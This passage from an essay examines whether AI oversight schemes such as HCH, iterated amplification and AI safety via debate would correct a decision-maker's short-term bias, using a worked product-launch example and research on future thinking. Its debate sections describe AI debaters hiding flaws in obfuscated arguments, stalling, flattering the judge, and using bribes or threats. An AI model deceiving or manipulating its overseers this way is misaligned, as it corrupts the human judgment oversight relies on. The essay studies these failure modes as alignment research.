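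The safeguard brings back part of the original problem. If the board can always overrule its AI, the board gets its momentary preference whenever it insists. The AI can remind the board of the plan it made a year earlier, but can't hold the board to it. Without the safeguard, the AI could enforce the plan, but an AI that had misread the board could also impose its mistake. Christiano expects few conflicts, because an AI that understands people well should be right on average when it departs from their present wishes. Wei Dai was less confident. The AI must first learn how this particular board would reflect, and he did not think this was obviously easy.

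### Can reflection absorb every better method?

Even if an AI could predict perfectly what the board would want on reflection, it might be wrong to follow that prediction. Christiano uses "actual preferences" to mean what the AI should ultimately satisfy, and he considers it debatable whether idealised reflection captures them. A person might become selfish on reflection and hold values opposed to their present ones. Christiano allows that perhaps no process of reflection would capture their actual preferences.

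Suppose the board does not discount for time and today counts its customers' losses in full. It holds the feature back because their losses of 150 exceed its own gains of 100. As it reflects, clever arguments convince it that it owes its customers very little. Once it gives their losses less than two thirds of the weight of its own gains, it launches the feature. The launch is not an error by the standard of what the board would want after reflection, even though it would have appalled the board before it reflected.

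Christiano nevertheless thinks that some idealised process of reflection is the best mechanism anyone can hope to find, because any other way of capturing actual preferences "can just be absorbed into that process of reflection". If someone proposes consulting the board of year ten, for example, the process can include consulting a prediction of that board. For any rival method, one possible process of reflection is to carry out the method and report its answer, so the best process must be at least as good as the best rival.

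That much is true, but it would be true even if every available method were bad. The argument doesn't identify the best process or show that anyone could find it. It also assumes that the person reflecting will faithfully report the other method's answer. A selfish board could ask its customers, learn that they mind a lot, and ignore them. To prevent this, the process's designer would have to bind the board to the customers' answer, and it would then be odd to call the result the board's own reflection.

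Christiano's reply defeats the complaint that reflection must fail because one version of it leaves something out, since a designer can add what is missing. But it cannot settle a disagreement between two versions, like the one between the advisor who only learned the facts about the launch and the advisor who also pictured year ten vividly. Deciding which of them had found the board's actual preferences would require an independent account of those preferences, and Christiano concedes that there is no "real ground truth definition".

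The claim that reflection corrects short-termism can therefore be tested only for a reflection process specified in advance, including who reflects, for how long and with what help. If that process leads the 10 percent board to launch, the claim is false in that case.

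## How amplification and HCH extend a person's judgment

Christiano has specified one process of reflection in some detail. The overseer thinks in rounds of a few days at most, with help from copies of the overseer or from AI systems that stand in for those copies. For simplicity, suppose the board is a single person who is both principal and overseer. In this section, launching the feature counts as short-termist by a fixed outside standard, on which a loss of 150 in year ten outweighs a gain of 100 today. The 10 percent board rejects that standard. We can ask whether the process would change the board's steady discount rate, whether or not that rate is an error.

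### Considered judgment

Before he described HCH, Christiano defined a person's *considered judgment* in *Implementing our considered judgment*, a post on Arbital. It is the answer the person would reach after spending a few days on a question, during which they can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. They can also consult an oracle that instantly gives their own considered judgment on any other question, which is what they would have concluded after spending the same few days on that question with the same oracle.

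The definition refers to itself, but mathematics can make sense of it. Let $J$ be the function that the oracle uses to turn questions into answers, and let $R[J]$ be the function that gives the person's own answers after a few days with access to $J$. The person can consult $J$ as often as they like, so $R[J]$ should be at least as good as $J$. The function $J$ is the person's considered judgment if

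$$J = R[J]$$

In that case, further thought with the oracle's help changes none of the answers, and the person has reached what Christiano calls a *reflective equilibrium*. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such $J$ exists if the answers can be random. It does not guarantee that there is only one, or that its answers are good.

Christiano thinks an ordinary adult would probably play a perfect game of chess with the oracle's help. To find out whether White wins from some position, the player tries each of White's moves and asks the oracle whether White wins from the resulting position. The same procedure answers each of those questions, until it reaches checkmate, which any player can recognise.

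A four-year-old would still play terribly. Christiano also doubts that the child's considered judgment about political economy would improve on their first reaction, because the child would not know to ask how to approach the question. He thinks there is a good chance that adults are past this limitation, but he doesn't claim to have shown it.

Christiano also imagines an answer that works like a virus. Anyone who reads it repeats it in response to whatever question they were considering. An oracle that always returned this answer would satisfy $J = R[J]$ but be worthless. He thinks such an extreme case is unlikely. People could guard against milder cases by asking, before they read an answer, whether reading it would lead them into a mistake.

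### HCH and its practical versions

HCH replaces the oracle with a machine that imitates Hugh. Rafael Harth, commenting under Christiano's post, describes HCH as a family of schemes that differ in which human they copy and how long each copy has to think. An impatient board member with an hour per question and a patient one with a week would therefore produce two different HCHs.

Christiano defines three versions that people could build:

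- In $\text{HCH}^P$, a prediction algorithm P predicts what a human would say after consulting $\text{HCH}^P$.
- In $\text{max-HCH}^A$, a learning algorithm A looks for the output that a human would rate most highly after consulting $\text{max-HCH}^A$.
- In $\text{HCH}^{\text{market}}$, a market predicts what a human will say after consulting $\text{HCH}^{\text{market}}$.

In the first version, P predicts only one human at each step, and that human can consult P's other predictions. Christiano expects this to give worse predictions in general than asking P to predict the ideal HCH, but it is easier to implement. All three versions aim at what a human will say or approve. In the market version, for example, traders would profit by guessing the board's verdict, regardless of what later happened to the customers.

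Christiano finds it unclear whether these systems would keep reflecting the human's judgment. His best case requires a human who is "suitably prudent and wise", and he thinks a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to serve the human's interests. If the board distrusts unfamiliar arguments, a clever assistant will have more trouble talking it into a bad launch, but a good argument will also be less likely to change the 10 percent rate. The board could also handle arguments prudently and still care little about year ten.

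### The training loop

In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, four processes run at the same time:

1. The human takes a question, such as whether to launch, and puts a series of subquestions to the current AI. After seeing the answers, the human gives a verdict. Developers record every step.
2. Developers use these records to train a second AI, the *human-predictor*, to choose subquestions and combine answers as the human does.
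3. The human-predictor takes the human's place and, with the current AI's help, answers many more questions.
4. Developers train the current AI to give those answers directly. Its better answers then improve the first and third processes.

The human-predictor saves labour because splitting a question is easier to learn than answering it. On the five toy problems, the loop needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the algorithm that stood in for the human, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls.

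The board's time preference enters when the human combines the answers. If the board gives year ten 0.386 of today's weight, the recorded verdicts will reflect that weight. The human-predictor will learn to reproduce them, and the AI will learn from the human-predictor. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to absorb value judgments in this way as it becomes more competent. But the trained AI does not keep the tree of subquestions, and it may learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. It might learn to favour launches of this kind. Its reasoning would then have no separate step where the board could find and question the weight.

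Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, recommends imagining a cautious AI assistant, rather than a human, at each point of the tree. Each assistant checks with its overseer whenever it is unsure what the overseer would approve of. In the launch example, though, an assistant that was unsure how much year ten should count would ask the board, and the board would give its usual answer.

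### The launch as a tree of questions

Suppose the board starts with a vague idea that the feature might annoy customers and puts the chance of losing their trust at 20 percent. It then splits the decision into four questions.

| Question | First answer | Answer after much more work |
|---|---|---|
| What will the feature earn now? | 100 | 100 |
| How large is the loss in year ten if customers stop trusting the company? | 150 | 150 |
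| How likely is that loss? | 20 percent | 95 percent |
| How much should year ten count against today? **(Time preference enters here.)** | 0.386 | 0.386, unless someone questions it |

The third question divides further. One copy can look for similar launches by other companies, another can estimate how many customers would notice the harm, and another can work out how many of those would leave. This research could plausibly move the estimate from 20 to 95 percent.

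The fourth question also has financial parts, as in the transit example, but the 100 and the 150 measure utility, so only the board's intrinsic time preference matters here.

A board that discounts the future at 10 percent a year values the expected loss at 11.6 today if the chance of loss is 20 percent, and at 54.9 if it is 95 percent. It launches in both cases. For a board that discounts at 3 percent, which gives year ten a weight of 0.744, the expected loss rises from 22.3 to 106.0, and the new estimate changes its decision from launching to not launching.

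The tree can also get the facts wrong. Zhu describes agents working to increase YouTube's revenue. One group proposes increasing views, and another, which does not understand how views relate to revenue, carries this out competently by counting every view three times. The drift toward measurable goals that worried Christiano could occur in the launch tree too, even though the tree is meant as a remedy. A copy might replace the question about trust with one about complaints in the first three months. The next copy would count the complaints accurately, find hardly any, and report that trust was safe, so even the 3 percent board would launch.

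One defence is *reliability amplification*, which combines several unreliable answers into a more reliable one. If nine agents were each right 80 percent of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 98 percent of the time. But copies of one person tend to make the same mistakes, so if one forgets about trust, the other eight probably will too. Voting also wouldn't help with the fourth question, because all nine copies would give the board's usual weight.

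### Can people divide up real questions?

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied *factored cognition*, the idea that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small, separate pieces of thinking. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes designs in which each worker has only fifteen minutes. In one, a worker leaves a partial answer and notes for the next worker to improve. In another, workers pass subquestions to each other. For example, a worker who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 might first ask another worker for 300 times 5,019. With no limit on the number of workers, the second design becomes HCH.

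Many questions are harder than arithmetic to split into separate parts. Ought worried that a large tree could fail even though no worker had made a visible mistake, because nobody could see the whole tree. It suggested letting workers retrieve a record of the entire tree and divide the work of inspecting it. However, people who can see only small pieces may find a large tree as hard to understand as the original problem.

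The evidence from this period is thin. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, said its early experiments were small and relied on people who knew the research background. Ought planned longer experiments with contractors. In a later experiment, participants evaluated claims about film reviews while seeing only one step of an argument. OpenAI, where Christiano and colleagues worked, said it had not yet used a real human as the training signal because that would complicate a first experiment. On the toy problems, amplification learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers, but an algorithm rather than a person split the problems into parts.

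These experiments also predate current AI systems, which may be much better than Ought's volunteers at dividing up a question. Even complete success would mainly support the first three rows of the table. Experimenters can check a multiplication, or compare a claim about a film review with the review, but they have no answer key for how much year ten should count.

### The inheritance argument

Suppose, then, that people and their assistants can divide up questions of fact extremely well. Let $w(t)$ be the weight that the board gives to year $t$, with $w(0) = 1$, and let $\hat{v}_t$ be its estimate of what the launch is worth in that year. The board's verdict depends on

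$$V = \sum_{t} w(t)\,\hat{v}_t$$

and it launches if $V$ is above zero. Better answers lower in the tree improve the estimates, until $\hat{v}_0$ is 100 and $\hat{v}_{10}$ is −150. They leave $w(t)$ as it was. The board then launches if $w(10)$ is below two thirds, and 0.386 is well below. More copies make the board more likely to reach the verdict that its own weights imply, so the process inherits its short-termism along with its other priorities.

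A present-biased board may do no better. With a 3 percent discount rate and a $\beta$ of 0.6, its $w(10)$ on launch day is about 0.446, so it launches too. As before, the board holds back if the copies treat the launch as a plan for next year, but that depends on how somebody words the question, not on the number of copies.

Zhu's account fits the inheritance argument quite well. It describes Christiano's research as aiming to build assistants that would help people specify human values or make centuries of philosophical progress "to the extent that humans care about these things". The assistants aren't meant to do this on their own. On that description, a board that didn't care about the justification for its discount rate would get little help with it.

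### Asking whether the weight is justified

The inheritance argument treats $w(t)$ as fixed, but the definition of considered judgment doesn't require this. The board can ask the oracle any question, including how much year ten should count and why. Christiano expects people to use the oracle to find facts, better methods, and considerations they have overlooked. If the process also produces the weight, further reflection can change it, just as reflection changed the estimate of 20 percent.

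For example, the board might ask one copy whether an hour of pain hurts less because it comes later. The copy answers that it doesn't. Another copy answers that the board would feel wronged if its predecessors had made the same choice ten years ago and left it to deal with the consequences. Neither answer contains new facts about the launch, but a copy that considers both may decide that it has no good reason for a weight of 0.386 and raise it above two thirds. The board would already have agreed with both answers, but had never compared them with its discount rate.

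This can happen only if somebody thinks to ask. A person who regards impatience as just part of their character may never ask, much as the four-year-old never asks how to approach political economy. The question must also come up in training. Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions have to cover all the subquestions people will ask, so an AI that wasn't trained on questions about time preference may answer them badly.

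The board must also see at least one possible answer as a reason to change. An argument can persuade someone who wants to treat later customers fairly, or to apply the same principles to themselves and others. It is much less likely to persuade a board that, like Parfit's Proximus, simply cares less about what is further away and sees nothing wrong with that.

Even then, the copy at the top must accept a conclusion without having gone through the reasoning. Suppose it receives a report that year ten should have a weight of 0.744, which would mean giving up a launch it wants. It has some reason to trust the report, since another copy of the same person wrote it and found the argument convincing. But a board that accepts the reports it likes and sends back the others will keep its old discount rate.

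HCH can also fail because no copy does any thinking. In the comments under Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked how the chain of copies ever ends. A commenter called Vaniver agreed that if Hugh always passes a question on unchanged, the copies form an infinite tower that never does any work. Vaniver's solution is for Hugh to answer the questions he can and split the ones that are too complicated. If each copy instead settles its time preference by adopting whatever weight the oracle returns, then any number satisfies $J = R[J]$, including 0.386 and 0.744. Christiano accepts that HCH can have many solutions when questions never reach an end, and says that people would have to work to rule out the bad ones.

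If the questions do reach an end, the last copies must answer without help. In chess, the last copy only has to recognise checkmate, but in the launch tree it has to decide, using only its immediate sense, whether a later harm matters as much as a present one. The process therefore builds considered preferences out of momentary ones. The result can still differ from the board's original weight, as in the example about pain, but only if the board has other convictions that conflict with that weight.

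The order of questions may also matter. A board that began by asking about ageing and the chance of dying might end with a weight below 0.386. Similarly, Zhu worries that a well-meaning process might lead an overseer to almost any conclusion by steps they approve of, if their standards leave some choices open. He thinks this could be severe but hopes that more rational people are harder to lead astray. He adds that Christiano's research does not aim to prevent such outcomes, since a clever human assistant could cause them too.

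### One long thinker or many short ones

Zhu presents HCH as an attempt to capture what someone would think about a topic after thinking about it for an arbitrarily long time. Researchers disagree about whether it would do that. In an online discussion, a critic asked Rohin Shah where he and Ajeya Cotra got that idea, since nobody in the HCH tree thinks for long.

Cotra answered with the example of buying a house. With enough time, she could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities and compare their safety, prices and walkability. With many clones of herself, each could examine one feature of one neighbourhood while others combined the reports. The critic pointed out that this assumes problems can be split up. Cotra agreed, and said the assumption matters most when judging how good an AI's proposed action is.

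Christiano said the comparison with long thought was what he had in mind if all went well, and that nobody knew whether it would. He also thought it was unclear what it would mean for a human to think for 10,000 years. HCH does not automatically stay true to the person's goals, though people tend to presume that someone thinking for that long would.

Adam Shimi traced the comparison to Christiano's original definition, in which the person spends days on each question. But he contrasted HCH with *coherent extrapolated volition*, an older ideal that defines what people truly want as what they would want if they knew more and had more time to think about it. That ideal includes long reflection by definition, while HCH only describes a procedure, so its supporters must argue that the procedure has the same effect.

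Shah retreated to the weaker claim that the argument for safety needs only a large team of non-experts to be as capable as an expert. He said he had used the comparison with long thought mainly to make this plausible. The critic found the weaker claim more sensible. It may well be enough for forecasting the loss of trust. It is not enough for the board's time preference, where the hope is that the process will arrive at what the board itself would come to care about, because a team could match any expert without doing that.

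### Whether short-lived copies can change their priorities

Christiano once considered a tree with ten levels in which each copy had one day to think and could ask ten questions. He estimated that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could refer each other to stored material. He added that this depended on the human and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of thought, or roughly three million years. A commenter called cousin_it objected that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Each copy would have to learn what it needed from its predecessors' work and add to it before the day ended.

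A change in what someone cares about may be harder to pass from one copy to the next than a mathematical proof, which a later copy can check line by line. People often come to care more about the distant future gradually, for instance by raising children or living with the results of an old decision. Suppose one copy writes that it no longer thinks later customers matter less. The next copy learns of this change but hasn't gone through it, so it still uses the board's original priorities to decide whether to agree.

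The later version, *strong HCH*, removes part of this difficulty. Copies can send follow-up messages and use a shared memory, so in principle a copy could keep developing its view over many exchanges. But Ought points out that nobody can save a real person's state of mind and restart it later. In practice, a different worker would take over with only what the first had written down. Zhu compares the people in strong HCH to ants in a colony, which together can accumulate knowledge that no individual has. It is less clear that they could accumulate concern for year ten in the same way.

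Long experience may not always be necessary. People sometimes change their priorities after reading a letter or a novel, and one copy could spend its whole day describing year ten as vividly as possible for the next copy. If Ramsey was right to blame discounting on weak imagination, such a description might be enough. Short lives could also help, because a copy that exists for a day has no time to get used to judging the company by quick revenue. But if the board would give up its 10 percent rate only after years of living with the consequences, adding more one-day copies would not change the rate.

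## What debate can change in a judge's verdict

An HCH tree can leave the board's 10 percent rate unchanged simply because no copy asks whether it is justified. Debate makes this less likely because a system arguing against the launch has a reason to raise the question. If the board starts to doubt its rate, it may decide not to launch.

The board is still one person, who is now both principal and judge. Launching is still short-termist by the outside standard, under which the 150 outweighs the 100.

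### The game and its rules

In the basic game, two systems answer a question and argue in short statements before a judge, who picks a winner. Irving and colleagues would instruct the judge, for example, to choose the system that said "the most useful true thing". After training, developers can skip the debate and use only the opening answer.

A debate follows a single line of argument. In the holiday example, a system that defends Alaska and then switches to Hawaii should lose, because switching concedes that Bali beat Alaska. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best first move depends on an enormous number of possible games, but one game between two strong players is evidence of what that move is. Similarly, if both debaters are good at predicting which arguments would win, the one argument they have is evidence of how the others would have gone.

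Neither system has to defend a lie. If "launch" is the answer most likely to win, both can give it.

### What the complexity result takes for granted

To find out how hard a question debate could settle in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that answers yes or no. $H$ must run in *polynomial time*, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, $H$ can settle only the questions it can answer directly. If one debater may make a statement $x$, the answer to question $q$ is yes when some $x$ convinces $H$. If an opponent may then reply with $y$, the first debater needs an $x$ that survives every reply:

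$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y) = 1$$

Each further statement adds another layer. When the number of statements can also grow polynomially, perfect debaters and a fast judge can settle any question in *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose a debater claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are actually 78,498. The debater must also say how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes its claim about the upper half. At least one of those two claims is wrong, and the opponent picks a wrong one. They divide that half in the same way, and after about twenty rounds only one number is left. The judge, who could never have counted all the primes, only has to check whether that number is prime.

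If the judge believes that 9 is prime, the winning answer becomes 78,499, because a debater who gives the correct count ends up arguing about 9 and loses. The judge's mistake therefore ends up in the final answer even when both debaters play perfectly. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that for each problem in PSPACE one can choose a judge for whom debate works. Developers who use human judges can't choose the judge's basic verdicts, because people already have their own. One of the board's is that year ten has a weight of 0.386. Dividing 9 by 3 shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has found a comparable proof that 0.386 is wrong.

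### Human judgment as an oracle

The original result gave both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed games in which the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with no such limit (*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, 2023). They model human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions. One debater writes out its reasoning, the other points to a faulty step, and the judge consults the oracle about that step. Under certain assumptions, the number of consultations stays the same however long the reasoning is.

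Their motivating example is a language model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and "correctness is defined by human judgement". They conclude that a small, fixed amount of human judgment can replace extensive human reflection. That would save the board a great deal of time, but the reflection it replaces is the board's own, and the black box includes the weight of 0.386.

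A dishonest debater can also make an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Suppose the system arguing for the launch divides the company's customers into a thousand groups and claims that each group will stay loyal. Both systems may have good evidence that at least one group will leave, but not know which. If the opponent has to name the false claim, it will probably pick a true one and lose. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

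Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose that the opponent should only estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The first debater earns points by showing that an estimate is too high or too low. In the customer example, the opponent could give each group a one in a thousand chance of leaving, and the first debater could not reliably prove any of these estimates wrong. Some correct arguments also lose, if small doubts about their parts would overturn the conclusion. Three of the co-authors later found an error in how the main theorem handled this condition, and the July 2026 version corrects it. A human judge still decides the last round, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic errors in that judgment to future protocols.

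A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company. One of its explicit premises is good human input. Random errors by judges should cancel out over many training debates, but errors that always lean the same way will not. If the board's weight for year ten varied from day to day around 0.386, training would remove the variation and leave the weight at 0.386.

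Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. They limit the AI to conceptual and empirical research questions that involve no value judgments, which would probably exclude the launch decision. They also suggest that debaters might block types of claims that people often get wrong. Someone would have to decide that the board's impatience is an error before using this against it.

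### When the facts win

The honest side doesn't always win, even when only facts are in dispute. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a simplified game in which each statement truthfully reveals one feature of the world. The judge knows how the features determine the answer and updates correctly on each statement, but hears at most $N$ statements from each side. If the answer depends on $N$ features or fewer, either debater can reveal them all, so the verdict is correct, but if it depends on $N+1$, the verdict can be completely wrong.

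Delayed harms may be especially exposed to this problem, because they often depend on a chain of events. Suppose the company loses 150 only if customers notice what the feature does, resent it, remember it and have another company to go to. The board gives each condition an independent 50 percent chance, and in fact all four are true. With three statements, the system arguing for holding back can raise the board's estimate of the danger from about 6 percent to 50 percent. Its opponent can talk about something else. Even a patient board with a 3 percent discount rate would then launch, although a fourth statement would have changed its mind. A real board might notice that nobody had disputed the fourth condition, but the judge in the model draws no conclusions from what debaters leave out.

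A dishonest debater can also stall by raising objections that sound serious and take several statements to answer. In other debates the judge may keep siding with whoever spoke last.

A debate is more likely to reach the truth when the pieces of evidence are independent, because each of them then multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Suppose the board begins with odds of one to four that trust will collapse. One debater has evidence that multiplies the odds by 20 and further evidence that multiplies them by 8, and the other has evidence that halves them. The odds end at 20 to 1, or about 95 percent, whoever speaks first. Kovařík and Carey also show that a debate can come close to the truth early if there is a known limit to how much each remaining argument could matter.

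These results assume that the rule for turning features into an answer is known. If the question is whether this board should launch, that rule would presumably include the board's weight for year ten. A 10 percent board that launched after hearing every relevant fact would then have given the true answer.

### One debate before three boards

Suppose two systems debate the launch before three different boards. Each time, the launch side opens by saying that the feature earns 100 today. The hold side answers that customers will feel misled and that the lost trust will cost 150 in year ten. After that, the best arguments depend on the board.

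| Board | Hold side's best argument | Launch side's best reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent rate, had not heard of the loss | Similar launches elsewhere drove customers away | The forecast could be wrong | Hold, if the forecast stands up |
| 3 percent rate with present bias | In January the board planned to hold back a launch just like this one | Plans can change, and the 100 is available today | Hold, if the board stands by its plan |
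| Steady 10 percent rate | The loss is larger than the gain | The loss is ten years away, and the board gives such losses less than half weight | Launch |

The first board changes its verdict because it learns a fact. The launch side can still win by persuading the board that the chance of the loss is below about 90 percent, so most of the debate will be about the forecast. The judge needs help with the forecast, and a good opponent can provide it.

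The present-biased board learns, or remembers, that its leaning today conflicts with what it decided in January, but it learns nothing new about the feature. A board that regrets such reversals may hold back. But if the launch side has the last word and dwells on the 100, the board may reverse itself again. Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting this kind of trouble by changing the order of the speakers and seeing whether the result changes. If it changes much, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. The third board would pass this test because it launches in either order.

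The hold side truthfully tells the third board that the loss is larger than the gain, but this doesn't help it win. A debater's reward depends on the verdict, and the verdict depends on what the board cares about. Quoting Sidgwick on the equal importance of all moments would help only if the board found him convincing. Training therefore pushes each debater to learn the board's standards and argue from them.

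After enough debates before the third board, both systems might learn to recommend the launch, because each is free to choose its answer and keeps losing when it recommends holding back. Developers can use the opening answer alone after training, so the board would receive a recommendation to launch and might never hear the case against it.

### Debate as an amplifier

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) want debate to produce the answers people would give at *reflective equilibrium*, not just answers that please the judge. They use the term more loosely than Christiano does in his equation for considered judgment. They imagine a person who has all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think, and who has been shown their biases in a way that helps avoid them. They doubt that this is well defined for real people, and they expect some disagreements to survive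 it.

Where people would still disagree, they want an AI to choose an action that is reasonable on every view, or to wait if there is none. In the launch case, waiting means holding the feature back, so this rule would favour the long term. It would favour the short term if the choice were whether to strengthen a flood wall against storms in later decades.

Irving and Askell conjecture that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once someone reveals the bias could end up with unbiased debates, while a judge who is happy to have an ethical bias confirmed could end up with debates more biased than the judge was alone. If so, debate may improve judges above some threshold of ability and make those below it worse. Irving and Askell call this "only intuition" and add that the range in between could be very wide, or that the threshold could vary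 by question. Irving and colleagues had earlier inferred from the PSPACE result that some threshold exists, but that result concerns judges selected to suit the problem.

Majority voting has a threshold of this kind. If nine judges make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 73 percent of the time when each judge is right 60 percent of the time, but only about 27 percent when each is right 40 percent. Nobody has derived a comparable figure for debate.

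The three boards also do not fit on a single scale of ability. The 10 percent board could be the best reasoner of the three, spot every fallacy, judge the forecast perfectly, and still launch. A threshold of reasoning ability would then count it as a good judge even though it fails the outside standard. Its reasoning ability matters less than whether it treats its weight for year ten as open to argument.

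One experiment that Irving and Askell propose helps separate bias from a difference in values. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out about 5,000 job applications and varied whether the applicant's name sounded White or African American. With otherwise identical résumés, the name affected how often employers replied. We can know that the name should make no difference without knowing who should get the job, so researchers could test whether debate reduces the name's influence. A similar test would work for present bias, because most people would agree that, if the facts stay the same, the verdict should not depend on whether the board hears the question in January or on launch day. For the steady 10 percent rate, the test would have to assume that the date of a loss should make no difference, which the board denies.

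### Turning the board's commitments against its rate

The hold side has a better argument if the board's discount rate conflicts with something the board believes or has done. Suppose the board spent 70 last year on repairs to prevent a loss of 100 ten years later. Leaving other motives aside, that decision makes sense only if the board gives year ten a weight of at least 0.7. At that weight, the lost trust counts as at least 105, more than the 100 from launching. The hold side can therefore argue that the board can't justify both the repairs and the launch.

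This is the most promising way for debate to influence a judge's priorities, because the argument uses the judge's own standards to give the judge a reason to change. It could also show that the board had never settled its priorities, since it had not applied them consistently.

Kovařík and Carey expect commitments to work similarly between debaters. A debater who makes a general claim must keep later statements consistent with it, which they think should usually favour whoever is describing the world truthfully. Their point is about the debaters' commitments, but a debater could also hold the judge to the judge's own.

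Debate has an advantage over ordinary amplification here because it does not rely on a person to think of the right subquestion. Irving and colleagues point out that debate could work even if no human could find that subquestion, since a trained opponent searches for it. The hold side could read every decision the board had ever made and bring up the repairs, which the board had forgotten.

But the launch side can search the same records. It might find that the board once refused to spend 50 to prevent a loss of 100 in ten years, which implies a weight below 0.5. It could then argue that the repairs were the exception and that the board should cancel the next round. Both debaters would then have shown that the board is inconsistent, and the board could become consistent either by holding back or by giving up on repairs.

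Consistency is more decisive in an argument about facts than in one about priorities. There is only one correct count of the primes below a million, so a debater who lies about it must eventually contradict something the judge can check. Different sets of priorities can each be consistent, so pressure to be consistent will move the board toward the long-term option only if the board is least willing to give up the commitments that support that option. That may be true of many people, who save for retirement and would be ashamed to have misled their customers, but debate does not guarantee it.

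### Judges with no conflict, and judges who like flattery

Some boards have no commitments that the hold side can cite. Suppose a board has always refused repairs it would have to value at less than their cost, doesn't regret the results, and wouldn't blame its predecessors for doing the same. The hold side could describe year ten in full detail, and a longer debate would show the board more clearly what it was giving up, but the board would still launch.

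A different board may have paid for the repairs but also enjoy hearing that bold leaders do not worry about year ten. The launch side will learn to praise the board's boldness because doing so wins debates. Irving and colleagues want judges to penalise misleading behaviour when the opponent exposes it, so the hold side could point out the flattery. But calling the board bold may not be false, and the board itself decides whether anyone has misled it. If the board also penalises debaters who mention the repairs, training will gradually remove the argument that could have changed its mind. Kovařík and Carey also raise the possibility of bribes and threats, which work on any judge who believes them, even if the debater could not carry them out.

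The hold side can also flatter the board. It might say that people remember great leaders for their patience, and the board might hold the feature back because it likes being described that way. That verdict would be right by the outside standard, but the same praise could have persuaded the board to adopt a wasteful plan if its benefits were distant enough.

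## What deliberation does to people's time horizons

A debater can describe year ten to the board in detail, and a copy in an HCH tree can spend its whole day on the same description. Whether either would make the board hold back depends partly on how thinking harder about later outcomes changes the weight people give them. Psychologists have tested one version of this on thousands of people, mostly with choices about money.

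In this section, a choice is short-termist if someone takes a smaller gain now instead of a larger gain later, or accepts a larger loss later in exchange for a gain now. Most of the experiments use a similar standard, which leaves open whether impatience is an error.

### Picturing one's own future

*Episodic future thinking* means imagining a specific event in one's own future, such as a dinner with particular friends next spring. In a typical experiment, some participants do this while others do a comparison task. Everyone then chooses between rewards such as 5 euros now and 10 euros in two months. *Delay discounting* is the tendency to value a reward less the longer the wait for it.

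In *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit combined 174 results from 58 studies with 3,882 participants. On average, imagining the future made people's choices 0.44 standard deviations more patient, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.55. If patience follows a bell curve in both groups, about 67 percent of the people who imagined the future were more patient than the average person who didn't. These figures come from the preprint; a journal version followed in 2022.

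*A meta-analysis of the effects of episodic future thinking on delay discounting* covers 47 studies and gives a similar average effect of 0.52, though the two analyses probably share many studies. Tunney and Raybould provide a more independent check in *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*. They tried to replicate three published ways of changing people's patience. Imagining the future made a difference, but images of poverty and thoughts of death did not.

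The average hides a lot of variation. The table shows how the effect differed between kinds of study in the preprint.

| Kind of study | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Participants imagined positive events | 0.52 |
| Participants imagined neutral events | 0.18, possibly zero |
| Participants imagined negative events | −0.18, possibly zero |
| The imagined event included the later reward or its consequences | 0.71 |
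| The imagined event was more general | 0.39 |
| Participants were prone to impulsive choices, for example people with obesity | 0.60 |
| Other participants | 0.37 |
| The comparison group thought about the future without imagining an episode | 0.55 |

For the launch, the 150 is a loss, so picturing year ten vividly would mean picturing customers who feel cheated. The rows on positive and negative events offer only very weak evidence that picturing unpleasant scenes makes people more patient, though the estimate for negative events is too imprecise to rule out a benefit. The hold side might therefore do better to describe the loyal customers the company would keep.

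Ramsey blamed discounting on weak imagination. If he was right, people who can barely imagine the future should discount it more than others. Rösch and colleagues cite research on people with amnesia caused by damage to the medial temporal lobes, who have great difficulty imagining future events. They don't discount more steeply than other people, but asking them to imagine the future doesn't make them more patient either. So imagination seems able to reduce discounting, but a lack of imagination probably isn't what causes it.

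It is also unclear why the exercise works. Kinley (2024) argues from several experiments that the obvious explanation, that people feel some of the later reward in advance and realise what it is worth, may not be the best one. Another possibility is that vividly imagined events seem more likely to happen. A participant might then wait for the 10 euros because they feel surer of getting it, without caring more about the future.

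### Guesswork, habit and behaviour

Participants who describe a happy day next year and then say whether they would wait for more money might guess what the experimenters hope to see, but there is decent evidence that such guessing doesn't produce the effect. Rösch and colleagues graded the studies by how easily participants could have worked out the purpose. The effect was 0.53 in the studies where guessing was least likely, 0.20 in the middle group and 0.38 where it was most likely. If guessing produced the effect, it should have been largest in the last group. This evidence relies on the coders' judgment of what participants could have guessed.

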